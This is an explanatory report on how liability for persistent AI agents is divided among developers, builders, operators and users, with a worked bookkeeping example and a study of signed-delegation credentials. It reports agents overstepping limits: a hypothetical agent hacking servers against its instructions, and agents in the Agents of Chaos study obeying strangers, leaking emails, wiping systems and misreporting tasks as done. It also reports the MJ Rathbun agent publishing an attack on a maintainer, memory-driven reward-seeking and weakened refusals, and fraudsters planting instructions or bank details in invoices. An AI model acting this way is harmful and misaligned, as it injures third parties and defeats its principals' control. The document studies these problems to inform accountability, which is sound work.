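# Liability and attribution for persistent AI agents: how responsibility is divided between creator, operator and agent

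## Persistent AI agents, the people behind them, and what responsibility means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task and then carries it out through tools, for instance by searching the web, editing files, sending email or making payments. A persistent agent also keeps its memory, its credentials and its public name from one task to the next. It can therefore work for the same person or firm for months, often without anyone approving each step. When such an agent causes harm, several parties may have had a hand in it: the company that trained the model, the company that turned the model into an agent, the firm that runs the agent, and the person who gave it an instruction. Liability law decides which of them must compensate the victim. Most of that law is older than AI agents, and judges have had little chance to adapt it. Very few AI liability cases have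 reached the courts, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

### What a persistent agent consists of

The model reads text and produces the next step of a plan, but by itself it retains nothing between tasks. The agent builder wraps it in ordinary software, which passes it instructions and carries out the actions it selects, such as a database query, a click in a browser or a bank transfer. The software also keeps memory files. Before a task it copies notes that look relevant into the model's input, and afterwards it saves new ones. Credentials (passwords, access tokens, payment permissions) give the agent access to other people's systems. A name, an account or an email address lets outsiders recognise it as the agent they dealt with last month.

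A chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation lacks most of this. It can still do harm, but usually only through a person who acts on what it wrote. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips. An owner still had to take the money, whereas an agent with access to the payroll could have made the deduction itself.

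*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives a test for persistence, which it calls being "always-on". The same agent must be recoverable after an interruption or restart. It must keep records about users, tasks or tools that outlast the interaction in which it made them. It must also use those records in later actions, so notes it never reads again do not count. The agent does not have to run constantly. One that wakes once a day passes if it carries its records forward, but an agent fails if it wipes its state after every request, even if it runs around the clock.

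The test matters for liability because stored records can permit later acts. If an agent resets between tasks, its designer can largely judge its safety by checking the current prompt and permissions. That check is not enough for a persistent agent. A stored credential may still open an account long after the user meant access to end, and a summary written months ago may override new evidence because the software retrieves it more readily. Filtering the current prompt fixes neither problem. Research has not concentrated on repair either, and Ding and colleagues counted only 27 works that offered a way to roll back stored state.

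Memory and permission are also separate, though products tend to bundle them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including memory of past encounters, the ability to resume a task, and "authority persistence", meaning that the agent still holds credentials or permission to act after the original interaction ends. An agent that remembers a supplier's bank details poses one kind of risk, and standing permission to pay adds another. If the agent still has the password, that does not show that anyone meant the agent to keep using it.

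The parts of a persistent agent can change. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can outlive a chat, a model version or the machine that hosts it. A builder might replace the model in the fifth month and keep the name, the memory and the customer. What looks like one agent may also be several running copies based on different models, which *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats as already common. The name on an account therefore doesn't reliably show which component produced a given act.

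Consumers can now buy such agents. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes its Dots as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities". Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, calls them persistent agents and groups them with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats. With permission, a Dot can fill in saved website logins, and it will soon have its own email address. The user still approves every purchase, so for purchases, at least, there is a person who clearly agreed to what the agent did.

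### The parties

Five parties recur in disputes over agents. The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent builder turns it into an agent by adding tools, instructions and memory. These two are the agent's creators. The operator, often called the "deployer" in statutes, runs the agent for the operator's own purposes. The user gives a particular instruction, and may be the operator, an employee of the operator or a customer. The injured third party suffers the loss.

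Real supply chains involve more parties. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community. Its working list has nine kinds of actor, including the firms that supply an agent's tools and those that coordinate its multi-step workflows. The table summarizes what the group considered within and beyond the control of each of the five main actors.

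| Party | Largely within its control | Largely outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, safety tests, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Agent builder | Choice of tools, standing instructions, security, approval features | How the operator uses the agent and relies on it |
| Operator | The agent's permissions, the tasks it gets, human oversight | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
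| User | Instructions, monitoring, approvals at set points | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| Injured third party | Very little | Nearly all of the above |

The model developer has the most influence over how the agent tends to behave but knows the least about where it will end up working. The operator and the user know the setting, but they can do little to change the model's underlying behaviour. Much of the disagreement over liability is about whether control over the agent's behaviour or knowledge of its setting should count for more.

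One company can hold several of these roles. For Dots, OpenAI develops the models, builds the agent and supplies the cloud computers. The subscriber's role is less clear. A Dot works for the subscriber's purposes, which suggests the subscriber is an operator, but the European Union's AI Act does not treat a person using AI in a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. IMDA's group likewise preferred to call a private customer a user.

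### Five questions about one act

Someone who asks who is responsible for what an agent did may want to know any of the following.

1. Who directed the act?
2. Whose act is it in law?
3. Who pays for the harm?
4. Who is to blame?
5. Does the agent itself have any legal standing?

Whether someone directed an agent's action is a question of fact. An investigator has to establish which agent "did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation", in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In law, a principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose authority someone else acts. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an agent's action to a human principal "thin" identity, and distinguish it from the harder task of telling one agent from another. Long memory makes the link harder to find, because an agent may act on a stored note that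 nobody present when it acts wrote.

Once the facts are established, a legal rule still has to assign the act to somebody. Courts have long done this with machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automated car park, the contract was between the operator and the motorist, and the machine was only the means of making it. Courts can assign responsibility even when nobody chose the particular act. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court upheld cryptocurrency trades that two parties' software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The Solicitors Journal interprets such decisions as showing that courts tend to attribute a system's acts to the person or company behind it, but notes that none of the cases concerned a modern AI agent. The word "agent" can mislead here because, in the law of agency, an agent is a legal person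 with authority to act for another, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

Whether someone must pay for harm depends on the legal basis for holding them liable. In negligence, the victim must generally show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for damage caused by a defective product. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. Companies can use contracts to shift these costs among themselves, but the contracts ordinarily do not bind an outsider who was harmed.

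Blame is a judgement about how someone behaved, and it doesn't always determine who has to pay. An employer that pays for an employee's error may have done nothing wrong. Regulators also use the idea of accountability, which the Solicitors Journal warns against confusing with liability. A board can owe its regulator an explanation even when it owes customers no damages. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions".

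Standing concerns the agent's own legal position. A legal person is a human or other entity that the law allows to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and since 2017 so is New Zealand's Whanganui River. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to treat an AI agent as one. The Solicitors Journal states, without naming any exception, that AI agents cannot own property, contract in their own right or incur liability. IMDA's group agreed that they are not legal persons, as did the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, in a non-binding statement of English law published in July 2026. Whittaker explains that, as a result, nobody can be vicariously liable under English law for the failures of an AI system itself, although an employer can be liable for an employee who misuses one. Whether the law should give agents some standing is a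 separate dispute.

A hypothetical case that IMDA's group worked through shows how widely the answers can differ. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y and has told it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She instructs it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her details is stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent hacks into them. Z suffers further downtime and financial loss, and the break-in exposes other customers' data, which leads to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as high-impact but also noted that Alice was asleep and that the class might fill up.

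Alice directed the booking, but nobody directed the hack, which her standing instruction should have prevented. This makes it harder to settle whose act the hack was in law. When an agent follows instructions, a court can treat its conduct as carrying out the intention of whoever gave them, but this agent departed from its instructions. Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does, but Z never agreed to those terms. In negligence, Z might recover nothing from anyone, because the group thought it possible that every party had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, one arrangement the group considered would have a designated company compensate the victims first and then seek contributions from the others. If Y were that company, it would have to pay even though no one ordered the hack and Y might not be to blame. The agent would not contribute, even though it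 carried out the hack, because it cannot owe anything.

### The bookkeeping agent

The running example is a more ordinary accident. A small accountancy practice has used a bookkeeping agent for nine months. One firm built the agent on another firm's model. The agent reads invoices, keeps the books of the practice's clients and pays their bills from accounts the practice has given it access to. Its memory contains the wrong bank details for one client's supplier, so it sends $100,000 of the client's money to the wrong account. Nobody at the practice checked the payment before it went out, and the client cannot recover the money from whoever received it.

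The practice is the operator, and any member of its staff who gives the agent an instruction is a user. The two creators are the firm that built the agent and the firm that developed the model. The client is the injured third party. It has a contract with the practice but not with either creator, so any claim against the creators would need another legal basis.

The facts don't establish how the false entry got into the agent's memory. An employee may have mistyped an account number in the second month. A fraudster may have planted the details in an emailed invoice, which the agent stored and used much later. Or the software may have garbled a correct number while condensing old notes to save space. The payment looks the same in all three cases, but a typing error suggests looking first to the practice for responsibility, while a garbled summary suggests looking to the firms that made the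 agent.

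## How memory and long operation make an act harder to trace to one person

The bookkeeping agent's wrong payment has three possible explanations, partly because the agent had nine months to pick up a wrong account number. An agent that started fresh each morning would have worked from that day's invoice and instructions, and an investigator could have read both in a few minutes.

### What persistence changes

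The memory of an agent like this one holds instructions from the practice's staff, corrections from clients, invoices from suppliers, and summaries of all of these written by the agent's own software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent must therefore weigh where each memory came from, since a first-hand observation deserves more trust than a claim from an unknown source. It also warns that hostile text in the memory, such as bank details planted by a fraudster, can redirect an agent long after the agent read it.

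Summaries make an act even harder to trace to one person, because a model that condenses a conversation may merge two people's remarks or omit who made them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured what such notes lose. They had two small, freely available models turn 48 invented histories into notes, then tried to repair each model's notes for use by the other. The target was 90% of the accuracy the other model reached with its own notes. They never reached it using the old notes alone. When they also had the original history, they reached it in 34 of the 48 cases for one of the two model changes they tested. A firm that keeps only the agent's notes may likewise be unable to show who supplied an account number.

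An agent's behaviour can also change after release without anyone changing its code. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing makes stored facts less accurate, and how biases that build up in memory can lead an agent to depart from its original instructions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, without retraining the model. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it had any memory and 54.4% afterwards.

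In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents records of what had gone well or badly in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the customer or the business. For example, a service agent offered unrequested refunds because its records linked refunds to good ratings. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often real agents go wrong in this way. The result does suggest that memory alone can be enough to cause this behavior. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with memory, supports that suggestion, since attacks succeeded much less often when testers removed the agents' memory.

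An operator who restores an agent's original settings after its behaviour has shifted cannot assume that the original behaviour will return. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a written self-description that favoured careful answers, replaced it with one that favoured quick and decisive answers, and let the agent build up memories under the new version. Tallam then restored the original text. A second model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, one of them about a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

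Drift in an agent's behavior is hard to attribute to one person because no single decision causes it. The creator may have released an agent that passed its tests, and every later interaction may have been reasonable. Whether the agent was still a defective product is a question of product liability law.

Old instructions cause a different problem, since many have no end date. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turned short requests into permanent background processes, with nothing to stop them, and then reported the task as done. Suppose an employee of the accountancy practice told the bookkeeping agent in the second month to pay a supplier's invoices on arrival, and left the firm in the sixth. The agent makes the bad payment in the ninth. The employee gave the instruction as part of the job, so it remains the practice's instruction after the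 employee leaves. But nobody now at the practice ever considered this payment, and the one person who could explain what the instruction was meant to cover has left.

Operators also check less closely over time. After two hundred correct payments, few people read the next one carefully. Arbel and colleagues observe that users could in theory review every step, but that most software engineers let an agent finish and intervene only if they dislike the result. Constant monitoring would cost more than the agent saves. The operator's silence may therefore mean approval, or it may mean that nobody looked. An investigator who finds no order for the payment has to ask how the practice set up the agent and how often anyone checked it, which takes longer to explain and is harder to prove than a direct order.

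### Whose instructions the agent follows

*Agents of Chaos* also directly tested whether agents keep to the instructions of the people they work for. In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory files, a scheduler, messaging accounts and other tools. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, had access to email and the chat service Discord, and could edit its operating instructions. Each had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the team wrote up eleven cases.

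When people other than the owner asked the agents to run commands, move files or look up messages, the agents complied with most requests that didn't look obviously harmful, including ones that did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no reliable way to tell an owner from anyone else. The agent's files name the owner, but a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as one stream of text and cannot verify ownership. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently or most recently.

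In another case, a non-owner had entrusted an agent with a secret by email and asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages. With the non-owner's approval, it wiped its whole local email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall. The secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

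The first half of that conclusion is stronger than this case supports. The researchers had records of the conversations, so they knew who had asked for what, who owned the agent and what it did next. They lacked a rule for dividing responsibility among the people they had identified. The study also doesn't establish how common such failures are. It was meant to show that they exist, the software was at an early stage, and the agents resisted some attempts. Most of what the agents did also began with a human prompt, and even agents told to act on their own usually came back for detailed instructions.

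### The MJ Rathbun case

In the same month, an agent harmed someone outside any laboratory, and in that case the facts themselves were missing. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month, according to a copy of his first post on the Longterm Wiki. An account called crabby-rathbun, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to the library's code. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue" for a minor gain in speed. Shambaugh says in his four-post series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

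The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The post accused him of gatekeeping and blamed his decision on "insecurity, plain and simple" (quoted in Cyber Magazine, 2026). It also contained clear factual errors. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

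The operator came forward anonymously some days later and released the agent's personality file, called SOUL.md in OpenClaw, which Shambaugh reprints in full. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not "stand down" or let humans or AI bully it. The only real rules were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The file didn't call for attacks on anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The last line was an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned who it was.

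The operator said they had deliberately stayed out of the way, as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to schedule its own checks for messages, find projects and propose changes to them, and blog often so that they could read the blog instead of receiving reports. The operator's replies were five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, then kept it running for six days after the post without explaining why.

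Much of this is impossible to check. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. His best evidence that the agent acted without direction is the account's activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in. That pattern makes a human author unlikely, but it cannot rule out a short message from the operator shortly before the attack. The operator had an interest in playing down their part, and nobody outside has seen any logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so other logs may never become available.

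It is uncertain who wrote the personality file, since some lines have spelling mistakes and sound like a person's writing, while others sound like a model's. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and about free speech were added or changed. It is also unclear which company's model wrote the attack, because the operator switched between models from several providers, so that no single provider saw everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

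The exact scenario matters a great deal for liability. Shambaugh thinks it matters little, since in any version personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace, and that is fair as a warning to the public. If the operator ordered the post, it was the operator's own publication and the agent was only the means. If the operator wrote a combative file and then did not supervise the agent, the complaint is closer to one of carelessness. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the remaining complaint is that the operator let an agent with that freedom publish under the agent's own name with nobody reading the posts. An identifier that tied the account to its operator would have let Shambaugh name the operator in a claim, but he still would not have known which of these claims to bring.

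### Whether it is still the same agent

People treated MJ Rathbun as one agent even though its underlying model kept changing. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) gives a definition that fits this practice. It defines an agent as its recorded identity, its memory and its "body" (the code, standing instructions, tools and policies), while the model, machine and chat accounts are replaceable. The agent stays the same as long as each version of its identity, memory and body develops from the previous one through authorized changes.

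This engineering definition cannot settle who is liable, because liability falls on people and firms. Arbel and colleagues' "thin" identity, the link from an act to a human, can survive almost any change to the software if the records are good. Whether the agent is still the same one does matter for deciding which past instructions still count and whose history an investigator has to search.

When an agent's model is upgraded, it is still the same agent under Zhao and Zhao's definition, and the operator's standing instructions carry over. Liability for earlier acts stays with whoever ran and supplied the agent at the time. Later acts are harder to attribute because the new model works from notes that the old one wrote. When Goyal and Ray swapped their two models, accuracy rose in one direction and fell in the other, by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points, with no error message either way.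 If the bookkeeping agent misreads an old note after an upgrade, the fault may lie in how the old model wrote the note, how the new model read it, or the builder's failure to test the combination. In that study, about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes was lost when a model first wrote them. This would make the old model the more likely source of the error, although the study covered only two small models and artificial histories.

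Once an agent is copied, it is no longer a single agent. If someone copies an agent's files to a second server, Zhao and Zhao note, both copies have the same name, identifier and past. They also have the same unfinished instructions, so two copies of the bookkeeping agent could each pay the same invoice. Acts before the copying belong to the history of both, but each later act belongs only to the copy that performed it, and whoever runs that copy should answer for it. Which copy acted hardly matters to the victim when one firm runs both, but it matters a lot if a former employee has taken one. Zhao and Zhao's software lets only one cooperating copy act at a time, but they concede that this does nothing about a rogue copy with working passwords, which someone would have to cancel at the bank or the email provider. Agents may also be gone before anyone investigates. In a hypothetical by Arbel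 and colleagues, a home assistant calls in helper agents to speed up an internet connection, and the helpers have long been shut down when the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorized access to a defence contractor's network.

A sale gives the agent a new operator but leaves its memory and name unchanged. Suppose the practice sells its bookkeeping agent and some of its clients to a rival. The seller is still responsible for payments the agent made before the sale. In the United States, a buyer of assets does not ordinarily take over the seller's liabilities, though courts make exceptions, such as when the buyer is in substance the same business. But if the memory included the wrong bank details and the agent uses them a week after the sale, it makes that payment in the course of the buyer's business, and the client will seek compensation from the buyer first. The buyer may then have a claim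 against the seller if the contract promised clean records.

Inspecting an agent before a sale would help only partly because, as Tallam points out, a reviewer can read what the agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions. Outsiders may not notice that the agent has a new owner, and loss of reputation is a weaker penalty when the agent's name can be sold.

An act is hardest to trace to a person when the agent's owner has died. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death. The agent then causes harm, and no responsible person can be found. They compare the agent with a ship, which a court can seize when the owner cannot be reached.

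The same problem can arise in a more ordinary case, without a self-funding agent. An accountant who works alone dies, and the bookkeeping agent goes on paying clients' bills because the subscription renews itself and the passwords still work. A human agent's authority to act would ordinarily end with the principal's death, but that rule does not cut off the software's access. Clients can bring most claims over earlier payments against the accountant's estate. For a payment after the death, a client could argue that the accountant was careless to leave no one able to stop the agent, or that the executor knew about the agent and let it run. The creators might also be liable if the product was defective. If there is no estate worth suing and nobody else knew of the agent, the client may be no better off than people harmed by untraceable agents, who have no recourse, according to AI Frontiers.

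## Proving who an agent acts for: identifiers and signed delegation

An agent is untraceable when nothing it shows to outsiders leads back to a person or a firm. A name such as MJ Rathbun doesn't help, since anyone can type one into a registration form. Engineers have proposed that agents carry signed documents, which a stranger could check almost instantly. These documents can show whose authority an agent has and how far that authority extends, but not whether the agent is using it as its principal would want, which was the problem with the bookkeeping agent's payment.

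### How the proof works

The proof depends on digital signatures. The signer's software creates a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. To sign a document, the software computes a third number, the signature, from the text and the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes a limit in the text from $1,000 to $10,000, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can produce a new signature that fits.

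A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not who signed it or whether the text is true. A body that the checker trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a login provider, has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular person. For an agent, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. A trusted body checks who the operator is and vouches for the operator's public key.
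2. The operator registers the agent, which receives an identifier and a pair of keys of its own.
3. The operator signs a credential that names the agent and sets out what it may do, up to what amount and until when.
4. The agent sends the credential with its request and signs the request with its own key, to show that it is the agent the credential names.
5. The other side checks both signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and looks up whether the operator has revoked the credential.

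Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. It works only if the other side checks whether the credential has been cancelled, so a short expiry period is a useful second defence. A credential that needed a fresh signature every month would have stopped the dead accountant's agent within weeks. A copied agent is harder to stop if its private key was copied too, because the copy's signatures are as valid as the original's until someone cancels the key.

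### The main designs

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, focus on the identifier, which they compare to an aircraft's tail number, used to look up that plane's maintenance and accident history. Their ID combines a unique string for one running instance of a system with attributes such as a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or that it created. The company hosting the agent would issue and sign the ID, and send it whenever the agent contacts an outside service. The ID need not include the user's name, because the host can keep the link to a customer's account in its own records.

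The signature stops an attacker from inventing an ID in the host's name, but an attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the host also has to tie the ID to each message the agent sends. Chan and colleagues had in mind something close to a single chat session, so persistent agents need some adjustments. They suggest that an agent reloaded from a saved state should keep its identifier, and that the part naming the system should change when the model does. An investigator could then tell from the identifier alone whether the bookkeeping agent paid the $100,000 before or after an upgrade.

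An ID of this kind shows which agent is calling but not that anyone authorised the call. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes showing authorisation with three tokens, which are small signed files. The first identifies the user and comes from a login provider, as in "sign in with Google". The second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which contains the agent's permissions, an expiry date and an address for checking revocation. It also contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so that nobody can pair it with a different person or agent. Any service that trusts the login provider can verify all three.

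South and colleagues also argue that limits belong in ordinary software and not just in the agent's instructions. A user could give an agent a credit card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but the agent could misread the instruction or a hostile web page could override it. If a booking site stores the card and enforces a spending limit, the limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. For users who can't write formal rules, a model could translate a plain sentence into a machine-readable permission for the user to approve, though the translation may be wrong and the user may not notice.

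Many services would find it easier to extend OAuth, which they already run. It is the standard behind the screens that ask users whether an app may read their calendar. When the user logs in and approves, the app gets a token that works in place of the password. A server run by the service usually issues this token, so the evidence that the user consented is the service's own record. In South and colleagues' design, the evidence is the user's signature, which an outsider can check without relying on the service.

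OAuth doesn't fit agents well. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one program. Firms that apply it unchanged either let the agent reuse the user's token, so that every act looks like the user's own, or give the agent a long-lived key with far too much access. Several extensions address parts of this. In an "on-behalf-of" exchange, the agent trades the user's token for one that identifies it as an agent acting for that user. Another extension lets an agent start a request that the user approves later on a different device, which suits an agent that works at night.

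*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to limit delegated authority. Rich Authorization Requests allow finer limits than older tokens do, such as one payee and one amount. Transaction Tokens, which were still under development, would carry the original limits along a chain of people and programs so that authority shrinks as it passes down.

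Some basic questions about identifying agents remain unsettled. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts a discussion about whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The discussion took place in San Francisco in November 2026, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. A bank dealing with a copied agent would need to know which copy was making a request. No single body is in charge of AI standards either. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists six organisations with AI standards under way, besides the two in its title.

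Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published as an open specification in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. The customer signs a payment mandate recording what they have agreed to buy, and merchants and payment companies can check it before completing the sale. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price ceiling and a deadline. The agent may buy once those conditions are met. A signature on an exact basket is better evidence in a dispute because the customer saw that specific purchase before signing. The bookkeeping agent would have to work under advance conditions, since nobody at the practice looks at a payment before it goes out.

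| Design | What the signature covers | Who signs | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI IDs (Chan and colleagues) | The agent's identifier and attributes | The company hosting the agent | The service or person the agent contacts | Research proposal |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | The link between user, agent and permissions | The user, with a login provider vouching for identity | Any service that trusts the login provider | Research proposal built on existing standards |
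| OAuth extensions | The access a token gives | Usually the server that issues the token | The service holding the data or account | Some finished, others in draft |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A basket and price, or conditions for buying | The customer | Merchants and payment companies | Open specification, first published in 2025 |

### A credential for the bookkeeping agent

Suppose the client's bank accepts signed delegation, and the client has already told the bank that the practice may pay bills from the account. The practice signs a credential for its agent. On busy days, the agent delegates part of its authority to a sub-agent that handles one courier firm's invoices.

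| | Bookkeeping agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The practice | The bookkeeping agent, relying on the practice's credential |
| Subject | The agent's identifier and public key | The sub-agent's identifier and public key |
| Permitted acts | Pay invoices from the client's suppliers | Pay invoices from one courier firm |
| Limit per payment | $120,000 | $2,000 |
| Expiry | 30 days | 24 hours |
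| May pass authority on | Once, within narrower limits | No |

A fraudster hides an instruction in a courier's invoice, and the sub-agent asks the bank to pay $9,000 at once. The bank refuses. The bookkeeping agent could have made a payment of that size, so the sub-agent's narrower grant prevented the loss. The bank would also refuse a $1,500 payment on the third day, or any payment after the practice had revoked the main credential, on which the sub-agent's authority depends.

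The $100,000 payment to the wrong account goes through because the signatures are valid, the amount is within the limit, the credential has not expired, and the payment is for a real supplier's invoice. The bank cannot tell from the credential that the account belongs to someone else. A bank might catch the mistake with a separate check that compares the payee's name with the name on the account.

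The practice could tighten the credential by listing each supplier's account number. The bank would then refuse a payment if the software had garbled the number or a fraudster had planted a false one in an invoice, because the payment would not match the signed list. The list would not help if an employee had mistyped the number and the same mistake went into the list, because the practice would have signed the wrong number itself. Somebody would also have to update and sign the list whenever a supplier changed banks, which would take up some of the time the agent saves.

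After the loss, the credential would still make it hard for the practice to argue that a stranger's software had made the payment, and the client would know whom to approach first. The credential would not show where the number came from. Finding that out would depend on the records the practice and the builder kept.

### What a valid credential leaves open

An operator who wants to stay anonymous can decline to sign anything. GitHub hosted MJ Rathbun's account without proof of who ran it, and the agent could publish a blog without such proof too. A service can require a credential, but the credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would allow a linked email account to serve as the user's identity, and a throwaway address would meet that requirement. People who run agents on their own machines have no hosting company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues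 suggest an automated service for them, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites, but those certificates normally prove control of a web address, not the owner's name. They also expect some people to lend their IDs to others.

Shared credentials are a more everyday problem. According to NIST's blog post, people commonly give agents their own passwords. The website's records then attribute everything to the user, so they can't be used to tell which actions were the agent's. Many agents also carry long-lived keys that anyone who obtains them can use, and these are sometimes left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tokens that work only together with the agent's own private key reduce the risk of theft, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. Businesses can require their staff to use such measures, but NIST warns that consumers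 will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

Current standards work less well for longer chains of agents. As of April 2026, no widely deployed token carried a chain of delegation that a service could verify cryptographically, according to *AI Identity*. The IETF's draft on the subject, AIMS, was at an early stage. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard that South and colleagues use, would require services to check every link in the chain and refuse any grant wider than the one above it. It also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the number of links.

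A chain can also help an investigator. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up sub-agents with several hosting companies to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company demands an ID from each caller, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find them by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The example also depends on the telephone company refusing calls without an ID, since a scammer would otherwise not provide one.

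Credentials do least to protect against a stranger who gives orders to a properly authorised agent. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent passed its owner's emails to a non-owner. A mail server that checked signed credentials would still have given the agent access, because it was allowed to read the emails. South and colleagues propose limiting the damage through permissions, since a deceived agent still can't open an account its permissions don't cover, but this wouldn't protect emails the agent was supposed to read. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment submitted to NIST, proposes tying permissions to a purpose that a human has declared. Permission to "sort my inbox" would then not cover sending its contents to someone else. The idea is sound for simple tasks, but a person or a model has to decide whether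 a particular act serves the purpose, and if a model decides, the same stranger can try to persuade it.

Asking a person to approve each sensitive step would catch some of these cases. But NIST and South et al. warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, and the signature is then weak evidence of what the person knew.

### The privacy objection

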